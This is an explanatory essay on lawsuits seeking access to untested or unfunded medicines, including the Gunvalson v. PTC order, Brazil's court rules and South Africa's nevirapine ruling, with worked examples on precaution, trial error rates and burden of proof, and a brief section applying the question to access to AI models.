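# When rights to access a technology collide with caution about its safety

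## Who decides whether people get a new technology

In most countries, a company may not sell a new medicine until a government regulator has reviewed evidence that it works and its harms are tolerable. Where a public health system pays for treatment, officials then decide whether the medicine is worth buying. These steps take years, and some patients cannot wait or do not accept the decision. Since at least the 1990s, such patients have gone to court in South Africa, Brazil, Germany, the United States and elsewhere, and judges have had to weigh a right of access against the evidence, the risk and the cost.

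In August 2008 William Martini, a federal judge in New Jersey, ordered PTC Therapeutics to supply an experimental drug to Jacob Gunvalson, a teenager with Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The disease wastes the muscles, including the heart, and usually kills by age twenty-five. The drug, then called PTC124, was halfway through its trials, and the company had refused to give it to Jacob outside them, although his parents said it had earlier promised to. Martini (2008), in *Gunvalson v. PTC Therapeutics, Inc*, called the burden on the company "trivial compared to the potential harm to Jacob without the medication".

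### From the laboratory to the prescription

A medicine normally passes through several stages before it reaches patients, and a different party decides at each one whether it can go further. The developer first tests the compound in cells and animals to get a first idea of what it does and which doses are poisonous. The developer then sends the regulator the results, a description of the manufacturing, and a plan for the first human trial. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has 30 days to let the trial start or put it on hold. In Brazil, both the regulator, Anvisa, and an ethics committee must approve the trial.

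Trials in people then run in three phases. The sizes, durations and pass rates below come from the FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research. The questions come from *Nota Técnica nº 1/2026*, in which the Brazilian agency Anvisa explained the process to judges.

| Phase | People | Length | What researchers want to find out | Share of drugs that go on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100, often healthy volunteers | Several months | Is it safe to give to people, and how does the body absorb and break it down? | About 70% |
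| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Are there signs that it works, at what dose, and do sick people tolerate it? | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Is the benefit real, does it matter to patients, and does it justify wide use? | 25–30% |

Phase 2 trials often produce the first hopeful results, but according to the FDA's guide, they are too small to show whether a drug will do any good. Small trials can also miss rare harms. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in a thousand, a phase 1 trial with 80 people has about an 8% chance of turning up even one case. With 300 people the chance is about 26%, and with 3,000 it is about 95%.

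Multiplying the FDA's pass rates for the three phases gives a drug that enters phase 1 a 6 to 7% chance of getting through phase 3. Pharmaphorum's *Clinical development rates are falling* reports a similar industry figure of 6.7% for the likelihood of approval, down from 10.4% in 2014. Companies also drop drugs for commercial reasons, so the other 93% aren't necessarily useless. Still, a judge who orders the supply of a drug in early trials is most likely ordering one that no regulator will ever approve.

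After phase 3, the company applies for registration, the regulator's decision that a product is safe, effective and well made enough for sale. The amount of evidence required is not fully settled. The FDA's guide still tells developers to provide data from two large controlled trials. US law has allowed one trial plus "confirmatory evidence" since 1997, and in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (2026), Prasad and Makary, then senior FDA officials, made that the agency's normal expectation. A draft guidance followed in June. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), the confirmatory evidence could come from trials in a related disease, from other drugs of the same class, or from records of how untreated patients fare. European regulators can also grant conditional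 approval based on less data than usual, but the company has to renew it every year. Whether a drug counts as "tested" therefore depends partly on policy, which can change during a lawsuit.

Registration allows a company to sell a drug, but a public health system does not have to fund it. A separate body makes that decision, usually by weighing the drug's benefits and price against the treatments the system already funds. In Brazil this body is Conitec, which advises the national health system, the SUS. The doctor comes last and is the only one of these decision-makers who considers an individual patient. Doctors sometimes prescribe a medicine that the system does not fund or the regulator has not registered, and a patient who cannot get it has a reason to sue.

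Compassionate use lets a seriously ill patient use an unregistered product outside a trial, with authorisation. Under the US rules, as Martini described them in 2008, the disease had to be serious or life-threatening, there had to be no good alternative, the drug had to be in a clinical trial, and its maker had to be seeking approval. The FDA could still refuse if there was too little evidence of safety. Brazil has two versions. Compassionate use is for one named patient and is possible at any phase if early data look promising, while "expanded access" is for a group and requires evidence from phase 3 trials, finished or under way. In both, the doctor asks the company, which then asks Anvisa if it is willing to provide the drug for free. According to Anvisa, results from these programmes do not count as evidence for registration. These rules do not compel companies in either country to supply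 a drug, which is why the Gunvalsons had to go to court.

### Four things a claimant can ask for

A lawsuit can enter at any of these gates, and what the claimant asks for depends on which one is closed.

1. Pay for a covered drug. The health system has already agreed to fund the medicine, but the patient does not have it, perhaps because a pharmacy ran out or because two levels of government disagree about who should buy it. A judge who grants this request holds officials to their own decision. Safety and value are no longer in dispute.

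2. Pay for an uncovered drug. The regulator has registered the medicine and the health system has declined to fund it, or has not yet considered it. The argument is mostly about money and about whether the drug is better than what the system already offers. A judge who grants the request spends part of a budget that somebody else drew up.

3. Supply an unregistered drug. Here the judge has no finding by the national regulator to lean on. Some of these drugs have finished their trials and are on sale abroad, and the local regulator is merely slow. Others are still experimental, as PTC124 was.

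4. Stop forbidding a drug. The patient has a willing supplier, or hopes to find one, and wants officials to stand aside. The obstacle may be the general ban on selling unregistered medicines or a specific ban on one substance. The claimant does not ask the state to pay.

Brazil's Supreme Court (STF) has separate rules for requests that involve payment or supply, listed in *Direito & Saúde*, a compilation by the Rio de Janeiro state court (TJRJ). A judge can order the responsible level of government to deliver a covered drug. Requests for uncovered drugs are refused by default, unless the patient proves that an exception applies. The exceptions for unregistered drugs are narrower, and courts cannot order the state to supply experimental drugs. In *Medicamento não registrado na Anvisa*, Justice Barroso (2023) proposed a similar scheme because registration protects public health by attesting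 to a drug's efficacy, safety and quality and bringing its price under control. Under his scheme, patients could still get experimental drugs through trials and compassionate use.

### Claim rights and liberty rights

The four requests rest on two kinds of right. A claim right obliges someone, usually the state, to provide a thing. A liberty right obliges others not to stop a person from obtaining or using it, but nobody has to supply it. Requests for payment or supply need a claim right, while a request to lift a ban needs only a liberty right. Lifting a ban costs the state little, but it can still affect other people if patients who can buy an untested drug stop joining the trials that would test it.

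A liberty right can also do very little for the person who holds it. Jacob Gunvalson could not get the drug because the company, PTC, refused to provide it. Martini thought the FDA's rules already allowed PTC to do so, so a ruling that the government must not interfere would not have helped him.

The rights a patient can invoke depend largely on the country's constitution. Article 196 of Brazil's constitution declares health "the right of all and the duty of the National Government". South Africa's constitution gives everyone a right of access to health care services, but limits the state's duty to what its resources allow. In both countries, a patient can go to court and argue that the government has failed to provide something the constitution requires.

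The US Constitution contains no such promise. Rutschman's *On the Judicialization of Health* recounts that lawyers have traditionally described it as a "charter of negative liberties", a list of things that government may not do to people. Some state constitutions go further, but this has not always helped patients. Michigan's has declared public health a matter of "primary public concern" since 1963 and requires the legislature to pass suitable laws, yet Michigan's courts have held that this gives nobody an enforceable claim. American judges still decide many disputes about health care, but they do so by applying statutes, regulations and private law, and a patient who wants care has to find a duty to provide it there.

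This is why the Gunvalsons based their lawsuit mainly on promissory estoppel, a rule that lets a court enforce a promise if someone reasonably relied on it and was harmed as a result. They said Jacob had stayed out of an early trial because a PTC vice president assured them that he would get the drug later. Martini accepted that this was likely, but added that companies have no general obligation to give experimental drugs to sick people.

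### Lawsuits as routine

In some countries lawsuits for medicines became so common that scholars speak of judicialization, the routine use of litigation to obtain treatment or settle health policy. In the 1990s Colombia created the *tutela*, a simple court action for constitutional rights, and patients used it heavily to get medicines outside the national health plan. Rutschman reports that the cost of health litigation there rose from US$1.48 million in 2001 to US$344 million in 2008, partly because Colombia's drug prices were among the highest in the world at the time.

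Syrett (2018), in *Evolving the Right to Health*, sorts judges in these cases into three positions. Some reject the claim outright because resources are scarce. Others treat the right as absolute and order the treatment whatever the effect on patients who are not in the courtroom. Syrett prefers a middle course in which the government must justify its refusal, often under a proportionality test. This test requires that the government have a legitimate aim, that its policy be a suitable means to that aim, that no equally effective policy intrude less on the right, and that the gain outweigh the infringement. Syrett is also less hostile to judicialization than health economists tend to be. A lawsuit can force officials to explain a choice they would otherwise make out of public view, and can unblock a process that has stopped responding to reasonable demands. However, a case about one patient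 keeps everyone's attention on that patient.

The problem is more acute with interim orders, which judges issue urgently before hearing the full case, often on the claimant's papers alone. The Gunvalson order was of this type, though Martini had papers from both sides and neither asked for a hearing with witnesses. The judge applied the usual four-part American test, based on the claimant's likelihood of winning in the end, the irreparable harm to the claimant without an order, the hardship to the other side, and the public interest. To meet the first part, the family needed to show only a reasonable chance of winning. The next two were bound to favour the family, because the boy was dying and the other side faced some weeks of paperwork. The test had no separate part for the strength of the medical evidence. Martini considered that evidence under the compassionate-use rules, noting that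 all reports from the trials indicated the drug was safe. The completed trials had each lasted 28 days.

The order lasted less than four months. The parents of another boy supported the company in *Brief of Amici Curiae Jacqui and Nicholas Fuca* (2008). In December the federal appeals court set the order aside for reasons unrelated to the drug. According to Bexis (2008), a blogger on drug litigation who quoted from the opinion, the judges found that there was no clear and definite promise, and that Jacob had missed the early trial because one of its doctors judged him ineligible based on his medical records.

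PTC124 later became ataluren, sold as Translarna. It failed in phase 2, and in 2015 the company announced that it had failed in phase 3 as well, according to MedCity News' *PTC Therapeutics Ends Bid to Seek FDA Approval* (2026). European regulators gave it conditional approval in 2014 but let that lapse in March 2025 because nobody had confirmed that the drug worked. The European Medicines Agency's page *Translarna* states that efficacy "has not been demonstrated in non-ambulatory patients", and Jacob could no longer walk by the time the family sued. PTC maintains that its trials did show a benefit, but it withdrew its US application in February 2026. It is unfair to fault a judge for not knowing these results in 2008, but the odds for a drug in phase 2 were public knowledge.

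### Why the question arises for AI

In most countries, developers can release general-purpose AI models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, without a regulator's approval. The developer runs the tests, decides whether the results are good enough, and decides who may use the model and for what. A drug company also runs its own trials, but a regulator decides whether the results justify selling the drug.

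People can still be denied access to AI, and they might bring familiar kinds of claims to court. A student or a disabled person might want a public body to pay for an AI service, whether or not it has already agreed to offer one. A researcher might want a model that its developer is still testing or has chosen to hold back. A user might want a government to lift a ban. In a medicine case, a judge can ask whether the regulator has registered the drug and, if not, whether it has taken too long. Most AI models have no such official finding, no application on file and no deadline for a decision, so a court would have to find another way to tell reasonable caution from mere delay.

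## What caution protects against and what waiting costs

Whether a delay is reasonable depends on the harm it prevents and the harm it causes. Anyone who evaluates a new product can err by releasing something harmful or by delaying something good that people need. For a given amount of evidence, a regulator can make one error rarer only by making the other more common. A regulator that rejected every drug, for example, would never release a bad one but would withhold every good one. More evidence makes both errors rarer, but it takes time to gather, and if the drug works, patients go without it in the meantime.

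### Weak and strong precaution

People who defend caution in law and policy often appeal to a "precautionary principle", but they use the phrase for at least two different rules.

The weak form of the precautionary principle holds that uncertainty does not excuse inaction. The usual example is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), which 172 countries adopted. Under it, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of "serious or irreversible damage". Part of the motive was past experience. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, by the time scientists had established the link between asbestos and lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. Principle 15 leaves other reasons for inaction open, so a government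 can accept it, examine a threat, and still decide that the remedy costs too much.

Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defines the strong form of the principle in two parts. Regulation should be the default wherever a product poses a serious threat to health or the environment, even if scientists don't fully understand the threat, and the seller has to overcome that default by showing that the product is safe before releasing it. Sachs does not demand proof of zero risk. Lawmakers choose the standard, which might be "no substantial risk" or benefits that exceed the risks. Drug registration is the main American example of this approach.

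Ordinary cost-benefit analysis has no such default. An analyst lists the results of each option, multiplies the value of each result by its probability, and recommends the option with the highest total. A death caused by delay counts as much as a death caused by release. The method needs probabilities, which analysts often lack for a new technology. It can be combined with either form of precaution. The European Commission's guidance of 2000 tells officials to examine the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, and Sachs suggests that a law could require the company to prove that benefits exceed costs.

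### Does strong precaution forbid everything?

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to the principle's strong form. If a rule forbids any step that might endanger health, it also forbids delay, because delay might endanger health too. Strict drug testing protects people from badly tested drugs but also deprives them of good ones, so a rule against all risk would both require the testing and prohibit it. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they attend to only some of the risks. They mind losing what they have more than missing a gain, and they tend to think of nature as benign, so they notice a new drug's side effects more than the harm done by the disease.

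One reply is that few people hold the rule Sunstein attacks, which applies to any possible risk, even on speculative evidence. Sachs's version applies only to serious threats. Sachs also points out that the FDA has worked this way for decades while the United States built the world's most innovative drug industry. This is a good answer to the charge of paralysis, because a law that specifies who must wait, and for what, can plainly operate, but it does not show that waiting does little harm. Limiting the rule to serious threats hardly helps when a disease is fatal, since the disease is itself a serious threat.

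Another reply limits precaution to irreversible or catastrophic harm, and Sunstein accepts a version of it. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he argues that regulators who face irreversible harm of unknown size should accept a cost now to keep the option of preventing the harm later. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) adds that worst cases deserve extra care because people sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a catastrophe, and because politicians put off precautions whose costs come now and whose benefits come much later.

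The narrower principle is hard to apply in medicine because every death is irreversible, including the death of a patient who was waiting for a drug. It helps only if "irreversible" means harm that people cannot stop once they discover it.

### A worked example

Suppose a new technology will save 100 lives a year if it is safe and cause 300 net deaths a year if it is not. A two-year evaluation would reveal which. Without the evaluation, any hazard would come to light after two years of use, and the government would then withdraw the technology. Waiting for the evaluation and allowing immediate use therefore differ only in what happens during those two years.

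| | If it is safe | If it is hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 200 lives saved | 600 deaths |
| Wait two years | None saved | No deaths |

If the chance that the technology is hazardous is p, releasing it now causes 600p deaths on average and prevents 200(1 − p). Waiting is better when 600p is greater than 200(1 − p), which means p is above 25%. With a 10% chance of hazard, immediate release prevents 180 deaths on average and causes 60, so a regulator would be wrong to insist on the evaluation.

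Now suppose that the hazard, if it exists, would kill 10,000 people and that nobody could halt it after release. Waiting is better when 10,000p is greater than 200(1 − p), so the threshold falls to about 2%. At a 5% chance of hazard, keeping Sunstein's option by waiting gives up an average of 190 lives and avoids an average of 500 deaths.

The second case also shows how a precautionary rule can avoid forbidding every option. A rule against any policy that might result in 100 deaths would rule out both choices, because waiting might result in 200. A rule against any policy that might result in 1,000 deaths would rule out only immediate release. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Daniel Steel requires that a precautionary rule not forbid the precaution it recommends.

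The example assumes that the evaluation always catches the hazard. If it missed half of all hazards, and each of those took two years of use to surface, waiting in the first case would be better only above 40%. The example also assumes that users would notice the hazard within two years. If they took four years, the threshold would drop to about 14%. Real regulators have more than two choices, because they can first let a few people use a product in a trial. The totals also don't account for who bears the risk. A patient who knowingly takes a dangerous drug is in a different position from a bystander who never agreed to the risk.

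The largest omission is how to estimate p. When nobody can, some philosophers recommend the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst result is least bad. In the example, that always means waiting, even if the chance of the hazard is one in a million. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limits the rule to cases that meet certain conditions, including that the probabilities are unknown or very unreliable, the dangers are realistic, and the decision-makers care little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees. Sunstein takes a similar position in *Laws of Fear* (2005), giving maximin the most weight for extremely bad outcomes whose probability nobody can assign.

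Gardiner's last condition separates many medical cases from environmental ones. A country that gives up a risky chemical usually keeps a tolerable way of life, but a patient with an untreatable fatal illness who gives up a risky drug is guaranteed only the illness, and cares a great deal about any better outcome. Maximin therefore gives that patient no reason to wait, though it might still justify caution on behalf of other people.

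### How strict should a trial be for a deadly disease?

Regulators could also vary the evidence they require according to how bad the disease is. By convention, a drug trial allows a useless drug a 2.5% chance of passing by luck, whatever the disease. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculates what that chance should be to minimize total harm to patients. Drug statisticians call approving a useless drug a Type I error and rejecting a good one a Type II error. Writers on chemical hazards, including Sachs, often reverse these labels because their tests start from the assumption that a substance is harmless.

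The method appears in full in an earlier working paper, Montazerhodjat and Lo's *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2015). They imagined a trial that divides patients evenly between a new drug and a placebo, or an existing treatment if there is one. The drug is equally likely to have a modest benefit of fixed size or to have no benefit and cause side effects. They then estimated the harm from each error using a 2010 study of the burden of disease in the United States.

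The severity score for each disease, between 0 and 1, is the year's deaths plus a measure of the disability it caused, divided by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. The side effects of medical treatment score 0.07, and the analysis used that figure for every disease. Rejecting a good drug for pancreatic cancer therefore does each patient about ten times as much harm as approving a useless one. For prostate cancer, approving the useless drug does more harm.

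They also counted the harm from the trial itself. Some participants take a drug that does nothing for them, and each additional participant delays a working drug for everyone with the disease. Finally, they found the trial size and pass mark that gave the lowest expected harm.

| Disease | Severity | Patients in each group | Best chance of passing a useless drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
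| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 1,373 | 14.6% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2,087 | 2.8% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |

The 2019 version gives ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. By these figures, the usual standard is about ten times too strict for pancreatic cancer and somewhat too lax for prostate cancer. Under the looser standard, about 22% of the pancreatic cancer drugs that passed would be useless, based on the working paper's figures.

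The result depends heavily on the assumption that half of all drugs entering the trial are effective. Montazerhodjat and Lo report that if the share were 60%, the best figure for pancreatic cancer would rise to 51.2%. With a share of 30%, which is near the top of the FDA's range for drugs that get through phase 3, their formulas give about 11%. That is still more than four times the usual standard, but well below 27.9%.

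A looser standard could also lead companies to test more weak drugs, since each would have a better chance of passing by luck. *Towards More Flexible False Positive Control in Phase III Randomized Clinical Trials* (2019) warns that sponsors may respond this way to flexible error rates, and *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) analyses how FDA policy affects the quality of approved drugs through companies' financial incentives. If a smaller share of the tested drugs were good, the standard would need to be stricter.

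The FDA has kept the fixed error rate. Early in 2026 it issued draft guidance on Bayesian trials, in which researchers can combine new results with earlier knowledge. The blog post *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026) expresses some disappointment that the guidance's first design approach is to calibrate the trial to the Type I error rate. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) adds that a company that wants the flexibility of a Bayesian design has to do more work in advance to show how the design will perform.

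This analysis gives only limited support to a patient who sues for an experimental drug. It supports a lower approval threshold, which the regulator would set before the trial and apply to everyone with the disease. It does not support skipping the trial. Even for pancreatic cancer, the best trial design has more than 2,000 participants.

### Who has to prove it

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is unclear. Suppose that, in the first version of the worked example, nobody can tell whether the chance of hazard is above or below 25%. On the same evidence, the technology stays off the market if the company has to show that the chance is below 25%, but goes on sale if the government has to show that it is above.

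American law has used both arrangements. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, as it stood when Sachs wrote, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to prove that a chemical posed an "unreasonable risk". In 35 years it restricted only five chemicals. In 1991 a federal appeals court struck down its ban on most uses of asbestos, partly because the agency had not analysed the costs and benefits of milder measures.

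For drugs, the burden of proof is on the manufacturer. In the 1930s, a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than a hundred people, and the outcry led Congress to require review of new drugs before sale. At first, an application was approved automatically unless the FDA objected. Since 1962 the FDA has had to approve each new drug, so inaction by the agency now keeps a drug off the market.

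Under weak precaution, the government usually still has to justify a restriction, but it can do so with less than full proof. Under strong precaution, the company has to justify release. Cost-benefit analysis in principle puts the burden of proof on neither side, but an agency that must justify each rule this way bears it in practice, as the asbestos ruling shows. Where the burden falls also affects how much people learn about the risks, because a company that must prove safety has a reason to pay for research, while one that can sell until somebody proves harm may prefer not to investigate.

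The person who sues normally has the burden of proof. But where a constitution promises access to health care, judges may require the government to justify withholding a treatment, as South Africa's did over nevirapine, a drug that reduces the transmission of HIV from mother to baby. In Brazil, patients who want a drug that isn't covered still have the burden of proof. When a drug hasn't been fully tested, the side with the burden often loses, because neither side can prove whether the drug works.

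### The patient in front of the judge

Regulators and judges see different victims. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), a commentary from a free-market think tank, argues that the FDA leans towards delay because some victims of a bad drug are named in the newspapers, while the people who die when the agency holds back a good drug are in "an invisible graveyard".

A court can usually identify the person harmed by delay. The claimant has a doctor's letter and a prognosis, and may be in the room. The people whom an order granting access might harm are unidentified. They include later patients who will take a drug that doesn't work, and patients who will wait longer for an answer because a trial has lost participants. Suppose an order is certain to save one claimant but slows a trial, adding one percentage point to the risk of death for each of 1,000 other patients. On average, ten of them will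 die as a result, but nobody will be able to identify those ten or prove to a judge that the order caused their deaths.

Court procedure makes the difference larger. Judges hear from the parties, and the other patients are rarely parties, though another boy's family did file a brief in the Gunvalson case. Under the American test for an urgent order, judges can consider those patients only as part of the general question about the public interest. Sunstein's point about attention also applies here, since people judge a danger by how easily they can think of an example.

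Judges still have good reasons to look closely at the claimant. A right to health care would mean little if officials could defeat every claim by mentioning unnamed people who might suffer. Judges can expect officials who rely on those people to produce evidence about them, such as how many patients a trial would lose or how long its results would take. Patients with the same disease who have not sued are also absent from the case, and a ruling against the policy itself could help all of them, which an order for one claimant does not do.

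## When waiting became unreasonable in South Africa's nevirapine case

In August 2001 the Treatment Action Campaign (TAC), a South African group that campaigns for people with HIV, went to court over the government's restrictions on nevirapine, a drug that makes a mother less likely to infect her baby during birth. The restrictions affected most pregnant women with the virus. TAC, a paediatrician and a children's rights organisation won in the High Court in Pretoria that December. The government appealed, and on 5 July 2002 the Constitutional Court of South Africa (2002) unanimously ruled against it in *Minister of Health v Treatment Action Campaign*. The judges had to decide how long a government may keep studying a treatment while patients go without it.

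Botha (2001), the High Court judge, put the share of pregnant women with HIV at 24% and the number of children who caught the virus from their mothers at 70,000 a year. Nevirapine was easy to give, with one tablet for the mother during labour and a little syrup for the baby within the first three days. South Africa's regulator, the Medicines Control Council, had registered the drug in 1998 and approved this use of it in April 2001. The maker, Boehringer Ingelheim, had offered in July 2000 to supply it free for five years, and a dose otherwise cost ten rand, about one US dollar.

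In August 2000 the health minister announced that each province would choose two research sites and that no other public hospitals or clinics would have nevirapine. The sites began to open in May 2001, were due to run for two years, and covered about 10% of public-sector births. They offered HIV testing, counselling, nevirapine, formula milk and follow-up of the children. Private doctors anywhere could prescribe nevirapine to women who could pay. In the public sector, a nurse at a hospital in Vereeniging had to send HIV-positive mothers to another hospital about 60 kilometres away, and doctors at a rural hospital in KwaZulu-Natal bought the tablets with their own money.

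TAC was asking the state to supply a registered drug, which requires a claim right. But the drug was free and the state already employed the doctors, so the main obstacle was a rule that stopped them from prescribing it. Botha therefore held that the government had breached its negative duty not to impair people's access to health care. The Constitutional Court mentioned that duty too, but based its decision on what the constitution requires the state to do.

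Section 27(1) of the constitution gives everyone the right to have access to "health care services, including reproductive health care", among other things. Under section 27(2), the state must "take reasonable legislative and other measures, within its available resources ...". "Progressive realisation" means that the state may fulfil these rights in stages. Section 28 separately gives every child a right to basic health care, with no mention of resources.

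### Four reasons for waiting

The government's main witness was Ayanda Ntsaluba, the director-general of health. He and his colleagues gave four reasons for restricting nevirapine to the research sites, and the Court answered each.

One concern was that the drug might not work well enough without the rest of the package. A baby who escapes infection at birth can still catch HIV from breast milk, which Ntsaluba argued "negates all the gains" of nevirapine. Most South African mothers breastfed, so he thought the drug needed to come with formula milk and counselling. The Court found that his own data did not support him. Breastfeeding infects only some babies, so nevirapine would save a significant number of infants even without the package. Laura Guay, one of the researchers who had tested the drug in Uganda, had told the High Court that the mothers in the trial breastfed and received no free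 formula.

Ntsaluba and his colleagues also worried that resistance would make nevirapine and similar drugs fail when the mother or child later needed treatment. A few of the viruses in a patient's body may already be able to survive nevirapine. A dose suppresses the others, so the resistant ones become the most common for a time. The judges thought the resistance would probably fade. They accepted that it might persist, but considered the risk "well worth running" because an infected child's prospects were so poor. They said less about the mother, who would also bear that risk.

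The third concern was safety. Nevirapine had caused severe skin reactions and hepatitis in patients who took it for long periods, and the government said nobody could rule out the same harm from a single dose. The Court called this "no more than a hypothetical issue". It had seen no evidence that one dose at birth harmed mothers or babies, and both the World Health Organization and the Medicines Control Council had endorsed that use.

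Finally, the government said it lacked the capacity. Hospitals were short of counsellors, private rooms for counselling, and money. The Court accepted this as a reason for not offering the full package everywhere, but not for banning the drug at hospitals and clinics that already tested and counselled pregnant women. There were many of these, though they were unevenly spread. Surveys found that every fixed clinic in Gauteng offered HIV testing, compared with 40% in KwaZulu-Natal and under 15% in the Northern Province. Counselling was more common, ranging from 61% of clinics in Mpumalanga to 97% in the Western Cape.

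The two sides also disagreed about how long it took to train a counsellor. Ntsaluba told the High Court that a new counsellor needed six months of training, three more on the job, and another six under supervision. The Constitutional Court relied on the government's own trainer's guide, which allowed 15 hours to prepare counsellors for this programme.

### Evaluating a programme and giving access meanwhile

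The government also wanted to learn how to run a national programme before starting one, and the Constitutional Court agreed that this made sense. Researchers at the sites would find out whether mothers would use formula milk, whether they could prepare it safely without clean water, and how much the whole package cost. But the Court objected to how the government treated everyone else in the meantime. It said the policy confused evaluating a programme with providing care to people who could not reach the sites. The Court held that mothers and babies elsewhere should not have to wait for the best programme or for the money to run it, and that nevirapine could not "reasonably be withheld until medical research has been completed".

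That sentence concerned a drug that the Medicines Control Council had already found safe and effective for use at birth. The unfinished research was partly about logistics and partly the monitoring that normally continues after approval. Out of context, the sentence would entitle a patient to any drug still in trials.

The regulator had approved nevirapine on the condition that its maker keep reporting on safety, efficacy and resistance, because the data came from a single trial in Uganda. The government cited this condition as a reason for caution, but Botha drew the opposite conclusion. Regulators use conditional registration in a crisis to get a drug to the public quickly while they collect more data, and they can collect little if hardly anyone is taking it. The regulator had therefore already chosen access with monitoring, and the health ministry was adding a second delay.

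Wider supply would not have spoiled the research either. Staff at the pilot sites followed the mothers and babies who came to them, and could have gone on doing so if other hospitals had also supplied nevirapine. A randomised trial can lose participants when patients can get the drug elsewhere, but the pilot sites were not running one.

Neither court objected to starting small. TAC's lawyer conceded that a gradual rollout was acceptable in itself, and Botha described the research sites as a "prudent precaution" with a recently registered drug. The Western Cape, which a different party governed and which had dropped out of the case, was rolling out its own programme in stages. The programme already reached half the women who needed it, and the province planned to reach 90% by June 2002 and all of them by March 2003. In the meantime, doctors outside the programme could prescribe nevirapine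 if the hospital's medical superintendent agreed, and Botha built that arrangement into his order. The national policy, by contrast, set no dates and allowed no exceptions. The Constitutional Court also found it unreasonable to wait "for a protracted period" before even deciding whether to extend supply.

The judges also inferred from the pilot sites that the government must have been satisfied that nevirapine was safe. Thousands of mothers and babies would receive the drug there, and the judges considered it "unthinkable that government would gamble with the lives or health" of so many people.

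Running a pilot is weak evidence that a government accepts a drug as safe. In every phase 3 trial, researchers give a drug to hundreds or thousands of people before anyone is satisfied that it is safe. If a pilot counted as an admission of safety, officials who ran one could not cite safety as a reason to keep it small, and cautious officials would have a reason not to start one. The inference was sound here only because the government had designed the sites to study efficacy and logistics rather than safety, private doctors were already prescribing the drug, and close monitoring could do little to protect women at the sites once they had swallowed the tablet.

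### Reasonableness review instead of a minimum core

Two organisations that had joined the case to assist the judges, the Institute for Democracy in South Africa and the Community Law Centre, argued for a stronger right. They said that section 27(1) gives each person an individual right to a "minimum core", and that the words about resources in section 27(2) do not limit it. A United Nations committee had developed the idea of a minimum core while monitoring the main treaty on economic and social rights. In the committee's view, a state is, on the face of it, failing in its duties if significant numbers of its people lack essential food, primary health care, basic shelter or basic education. A state that blames a lack of resources has to show that it has made every effort to meet these needs first.

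The Constitutional Court rejected this partly because section 27(2) applies its limits to "these rights", meaning the rights in section 27(1). The judges also thought it impossible to give everyone even a core service immediately, and considered courts ill-equipped to work out what the minimum should be or how best to spend public money.

The Court asked instead whether the government's programme was a reasonable way to realise the right with the resources it had. The Court had already applied this test, known as reasonableness review, in *Grootboom*, a case about people without land or shelter. Under the test, a programme needs money and staff, and officials must carry it out properly. It must provide for short-term as well as long-term needs, and it cannot leave out a significant part of society, least of all those in most urgent need. The nevirapine judgment added that the government must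 tell people what the programme is. Only three of the nine provinces had publicly announced plans for extending access to nevirapine.

With a minimum core, a woman in labour could have gone to court for her own tablet, and the state would have had to justify refusing her. Under reasonableness review, she can challenge the programme, and if she wins, the government has to improve it for everyone in her position. This keeps judges from putting one claimant ahead of others, but it may be of little use to a woman who is due next week. It also gives the government more room when money is short, as it did in the earlier case of *Soobramoney*, where a patient sued unsuccessfully for kidney dialysis.

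Money hardly mattered in this case, which made the Court's review easier. The drug was free, and the Court ordered it only for places that could already test and counsel women. The cost of a full programme was disputed. The economist Nicoli Nattrass calculated that nevirapine with formula milk would save the state 341 rand per pregnancy, because treating infected children cost more than preventing the infections. The Court did not need to decide whether she was right. The government had raised its HIV budget from 350 million rand to 1 billion during the case, and the judges concluded that lack of money was no longer an obstacle.

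The government's lawyer also argued that parents, not the state, were responsible for newborns' health care. The Court replied that most of the mothers were poor and depended on public hospitals, so the state had to provide that care.

### What the Court ordered

The judges replaced Botha's orders with their own. They declared that the policy fell short of section 27 and told the government to lift the restrictions "without delay". Doctors at any public hospital or clinic could then give nevirapine if it was medically appropriate and the medical superintendent agreed, after testing and counselling the mother where necessary. The government also had to train counsellors and take reasonable steps to extend testing to places that lacked it. The judges did not require free formula milk because they thought the evidence was too uncertain, especially for mothers without clean water, and they left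 the matter to health workers.

The government had argued that judges could only declare the law and leave the rest to officials. The Court disagreed after looking at practice in the United States, India, Germany, Canada and the United Kingdom, where judges can issue binding orders to government, though some rarely do. But it allowed the government to change its approach if "equally appropriate or better methods" of preventing transmission became available.

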